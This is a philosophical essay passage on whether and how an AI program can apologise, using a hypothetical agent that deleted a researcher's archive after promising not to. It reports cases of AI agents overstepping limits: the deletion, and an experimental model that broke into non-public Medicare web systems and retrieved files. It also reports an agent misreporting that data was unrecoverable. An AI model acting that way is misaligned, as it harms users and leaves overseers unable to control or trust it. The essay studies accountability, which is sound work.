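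If a program met all these conditions, people on both sides could agree that it had changed in a lasting way and had tried to repair the harm without being prompted. They could check the logs to see whether it had become more careful and whether it had reported the deletion before anyone complained.

The other two requirements would remain in dispute. Véliz would say that an agent without feelings can't recognise a wrong as a wrong, however accurately it sorts permitted deletions from forbidden ones. She could similarly argue about priority that if nothing matters to the program, it is hard to call giving up disk space for Ruth's sake a sacrifice. Björnsson and Hess would reply that a company has no feelings either and can still give up profits it was trying to make.

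More tests wouldn't settle this, because the two sides could agree about everything the program did. The sceptic can currently point to mistakes that a person who cared about Ruth would be unlikely to make, such as deleting the archive after agreeing to leave it alone. But if the program stopped making such mistakes, she could no longer use them as evidence that it didn't understand, and she would have to argue that Ruth was owed the feeling itself.

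## Which parts of the exchange an AI can complete

Ruth can ask the program for more than the three sentences on her screen, even if nobody ever finds out whether it feels anything. She might want a true account of what happened, an admission that it was wrong, and an affirmation that she deserved better. She might also want repair, a commitment she can believe, and remorse, the only one of these that is by definition a feeling.

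### What Ruth can ask of the program

To give a true account, the program would have to tell Ruth which files are gone, whether copies exist and why it deleted the files. None of this requires feeling, and Colin might even leave out the worst parts if he were distraught. The program can take most of the facts from the server's logs. Ruth should still check them herself, because the Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered.

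Its reasons are harder to establish, since it may come up with a plausible motive afterwards, as people sometimes do. But developers can test its explanation in a way that nobody could test Colin's. *The Artificial Self* points out that people can copy an AI system, pause it and return it to an earlier state. Suppose the program claimed that it had mistaken the archive for temporary files. The developers could restore it to the moment before the deletion, then run it 100 times with the archive under its old name and 100 times with the archive clearly labelled. If it deleted the archive in about 40 of each 100 runs, the excuse would probably be false.

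Admitting wrongdoing takes more than stating the facts, and people can sound sorry without doing it. In 2020, after an automated scheme had wrongly issued 470,000 debts to Australians on welfare, Prime Minister Scott Morrison told parliament that he "would apologise for any hurt or harm" in how the government had dealt with the issue. ZDNet's *Robo-debt class action to continue despite Morrison's lacklustre apology* quotes an opponent, Mark Dreyfus, who asked why Morrison couldn't just say "we got this wrong". Morrison may have felt terrible, but in that sentence he didn't admit that the government had done anything wrong.

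The program has the opposite problem, because it may admit to anything. "That was wrong" counts as an admission only if the program stands by it. If a colleague told the program the next day that the archive was clutter and that deleting it was sensible, and the program agreed with him too, its admission to Ruth would be worth very little. If it disagreed, and refused to delete similar files for the same reason, it would be acting like someone who accepts that the deletion was wrong.

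In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we can understand these systems as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". Roughly, a quasi-belief is a state that makes a system behave as if it had the belief. A stable quasi-belief that the deletion was wrong would give Ruth most of what she wants from an admission, since she could hold the program to it in later disputes. Véliz would disagree, because she thinks a being that can't feel can't value anything.

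When Colin tells Ruth that she deserved better, it matters that he is the one saying it. On Hieronymi's account, his act implied that he could treat her this way, and he is now withdrawing that claim. The program may never have made such a claim. If it has no attitude to Ruth, deleting the recordings expressed no contempt for her, and it has no insult to withdraw. If it does have something like an attitude, it could show a better one by asking her which recordings to look for first instead of deciding for her.

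Other people can also affirm that Ruth deserved better. The head of the group could tell everyone at a meeting that Ruth's work mattered and that nobody should have given the program the power to delete it. Ruth may care more about this than about anything the program writes, because she has to work with these people.

The program would probably do best at repair. It could search every backup in the building overnight and write to everyone Ruth interviewed in case they had kept a copy. It doesn't need to feel anything to do this, but it does need to know what would count as putting things right. Otherwise it might use her notes to generate new recordings in the voices of the people she interviewed, which would fill the archive again but be worthless as a record of what they said.

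People can make a similar mistake. The consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its $440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government that was written with help from generative AI and contained made-up references. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* quotes Christopher Rudge, the academic who found the errors, complaining that the corrected version had several references in place of a single fake one. This suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on any particular source. The firm had replaced the references without changing the claim.

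A commitment is harder for the program to give. *The Artificial Self* asks what an AI's promise means and how anyone could hold the AI accountable for breaking it. Colin's promise is worth something because he will remember it next year and have something to lose if he breaks it. The program's promise may have no effect after the conversation ends unless someone saves it. If the developers removed the program's permission to delete files, Ruth's files would be safe, but she would be relying on the developers, not the program's promise.

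A user could begin to rely on an AI's promise not to delete her files if the AI kept a record of the promise and then left the files alone on fifty occasions when it badly needed space and could have deleted them. This would require something that lasts from one task to the next but, as far as anyone can tell, it wouldn't require feeling.

Remorse is different because a program that feels nothing cannot have it, however it behaves. If the program does feel something, Ruth has no reliable way to find out. Other people can pay for the recovery or promise her better safeguards, but they cannot feel remorse on the program's behalf. She may have to do without remorse, as victims often do when a human wrongdoer dies, disappears or never cares.

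### Which program is apologising

If Ruth waits a week before she confronts the program, it may have no record of what it did. She could be starting a new conversation with the same model, or the developers could have replaced it. She then has to ask whether the program that apologises is the one that wronged her.

Philosophers disagree about what a user of a language model is talking to. Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even if no single machine holds it throughout. Similarly, one computer can pass the text of a conversation to the next, and if the character stays consistent, the user may be talking to one lasting thing.

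Jonathan Birch rejects this view and associates it with Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character. These connections come in degrees, and Parfit thought responsibility might vary with them, so a convict who now has little in common with the man who committed the crime may deserve less punishment.

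If Chalmers is right, a new conversation without saved notes is a new entity, so its statement "I deleted it" would be false. But memory can't be all that matters. Suppose Colin fell off his bicycle on the way home and lost all memory of that evening. John Locke, who tied personal identity to memory, would have said that Colin was the same man but not the same person. Most people would still expect him to apologise once Ruth had shown him the logs. He could say, "I don't remember it, but I did it, and it was wrong." He is still the colleague who agreed to leave the archive alone, he can recognise his own impatience in what he did, and he can feel guilty about it now.

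The program in a new conversation is like Colin with amnesia in that it still has the priorities that led to the deletion. But many copies of the model may be running at once, all with the same priorities. One of them might be helping a student in Lima with her homework. It would be absurd for that copy to apologise to Ruth, because it has done nothing to her. In Watson's terms, the fault may be attributable to the model, and so present in every copy, but only one copy deleted the archive.

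| Who writes to Ruth | Connection to the deletion | Closest human case | What it could truthfully write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program in the same conversation | The deletion is part of the text | Colin | "I deleted it." |
| The program in a new task, with saved notes | A record and the same priorities | Colin with amnesia | "My records show that I deleted it." |
| A copy working for someone else | The same priorities | A colleague with Colin's character | "I might have done the same." |
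| A later model | A record, at most | Colin's replacement | "An earlier model deleted it." |

The second row is debatable because it assumes that saved notes and unchanged priorities are enough to make the program the same agent, which Birch would probably deny.

Users can also reset a conversation with an AI. As *The Artificial Self* explains, the user then learns from each attempt while the AI starts again with no memory of it. Colin gives one answer and has to live with it, but Ruth could keep accusing the program and resetting it until she got an apology she liked. If it apologised in eight attempts and defended the deletion in two, it would be hard to say which was its real answer.

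Developers can influence what a model means by "I". *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to identify with their weights (the numbers that training sets), a single instance, their model family, a goal or a preference. Each has its own criteria for continuing to exist. A model that identified with a single instance might tell Ruth that the instance that deleted her archive no longer exists. One that identified with its family might apologise for models it had replaced. Neither answer should decide who owes Ruth an apology, because Colin would still owe her one even if he came to believe that he was a new person every morning.

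In the program's case, the company is in a much better position than any later model to apologise as officials do for their predecessors. In 2008 the Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd apologised in parliament for the laws and policies under which earlier governments had taken Indigenous children from their families. He hadn't made those policies, but he spoke for a state that had. The state could change its laws and pay compensation, and his successors would inherit the apology. A model family has nothing like a parliament or a treasury, and one model can't bind the next.

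### Taking responsibility for what a program did

If the developers were careless, they owe Ruth an apology for their carelessness. If they tested the program thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the deletion, it is harder to say what anyone owes her. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a responsibility gap as an outcome that seems to result from agency, although no agent seems to bear any responsibility for it.

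One response is to hold the AI itself responsible, but *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports the objection that punishing an AI would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Another response, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* takes from Sven Nyholm, is that the responsibility gap is often an illusion, because what an AI "does" is frequently something it does together with a group of people, including the developers who design and supervise it. The developers would then be partly responsible, but not necessarily to blame, since people who work together carefully can still have an accident.

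Some philosophers think a person can take responsibility for something that wasn't her fault. In "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001), Susan Wolf describes a virtue that she says has no name, which is the willingness to answer for the results of one's actions, even when they go beyond anything one is to blame for. A careful truck driver lacks this virtue if he kills a child and then says it has nothing to do with him. Wolf compares the virtue to generosity, since both involve giving more than justice requires.

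David Enoch goes further in "Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency" (2012). He thinks some events, such as the harm that a faultless driver causes or the acts of one's country, lie just outside a person's agency, in what he calls its penumbra. A person isn't responsible for these events at first, but she may have a duty to take responsibility for them. Taking responsibility makes her responsible, much as making a promise creates an obligation. In *Ways to Be Blameworthy* (2019), Elinor Mason argues that people in close relationships should sometimes accept blame for inadvertent wrongs, because insisting on their innocence would show too little respect for the relationship.

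The head of Ruth's group chose the program, gave it access to the server and benefits from its work, so the deletion plausibly falls within Enoch's penumbra even though she didn't do it herself. Mason's view covers it less easily, because it concerns a person's own acts.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens applied a similar idea to armed robots in "Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare" (2015). They proposed that someone of sufficiently high rank could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever a robot did. Maximilian Kiener rejects this in "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022). He argues instead that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI causes, before or after it happens, simply by declaring that they will answer for it.

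Kiener's proposal is more plausible. Agreeing to go to prison for what a robot does can't make an officer deserve it, but she can agree to explain what happened, listen to the victims and help put things right, and they can then hold her to it. It also helps to settle in advance who will do this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how an AI could keep working long after its owner has gone, and then cause harm when it has no identifiable owner.

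But a volunteer's apology may not answer the wrong the victim suffered. If a kind stranger read about the archive and wrote to Ruth to take full responsibility, Ruth would be baffled. An apology from the head of the group makes more sense, because the head is connected to what happened. Yet the head didn't agree to leave the archive alone and then delete it. If the deletion showed disregard for Ruth, that disregard was never the head's, so the head can't disown it.

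How serious this objection is depends on whether the program can wrong Ruth. If it can, its wrong remains unanswered however well the head behaves, just as Colin's would if his mother paid for the recovery. If it can't, Ruth has suffered a loss, and people may also have wronged her, but they can answer for that themselves. A critic who says that the program can't mean an apology because it has no attitudes should also doubt that it had an attitude it needed to apologise for.

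The difficult case is an agent that can wrong people but can't answer for it, which is roughly how Shoemaker once described companies. In that case, the head could give Ruth an explanation, repair and better safeguards, but nobody could give her the wrongdoer's own change of mind.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding them and found a way into non-public parts of a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's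 medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Services Australia, which runs the website, until 10 September. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

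OpenAI could apologise for its agent's break-in, for its own decision to run the agent without enough safeguards, or for taking at least four weeks to tell anyone. It can't be to blame for all of the remaining delay, because some of it happened inside the Australian government.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon was speaking for the company about its own conduct, so he clearly had standing to make this admission. He explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but agreed that it should have given notice even with partial information.

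He could also point to a change in OpenAI's behaviour. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. One quick warning, sent under intense scrutiny, is limited evidence of reform, but it is the right kind of evidence because the company had changed the conduct it was apologising for.

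OpenAI's apology for the break-in itself is less clear. The company's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) begins by saying that "our models" accessed the websites in unauthorised ways, adds that OpenAI should have handled its response better, and then says "We are sorry". At the hearing, Kwon said the breach "should not have happened" and called it accidental. In these statements, OpenAI accepts that something went wrong but doesn't say what it did wrong before the break-in.

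OpenAI mentions in its statement that the model was running without all the safeguards used in its public products. It has since blocked live internet access in such research environments and added monitoring that it says would have caught the activity. A fuller apology would have connected these facts, perhaps with the words, "We gave an experimental model internet access without adequate safeguards, and that was wrong."

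The committee questioned Kwon, not the model, and a letter of apology from the model would probably have added little. An accurate record of what the model did would have been more useful. OpenAI said in its September email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. The company may have learned more in the meantime, but Services Australia needed to know about the retrieved credentials to protect its systems.

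On the other hand, OpenAI came forward. Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email. Admitting something nobody else has noticed is good evidence that an apology isn't just a response to being caught, though the evidence would have been stronger if OpenAI had come forward in August. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company also offered some repair, promising technical support for the affected agencies and a task force with independent experts.

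Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded to the apology by calling OpenAI constructive and open, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, but his government still decided to regulate AI companies. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident. They include requiring companies to report when AI systems misbehave or cause cyber incidents, which had been voluntary until then. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties on AI companies, and intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.
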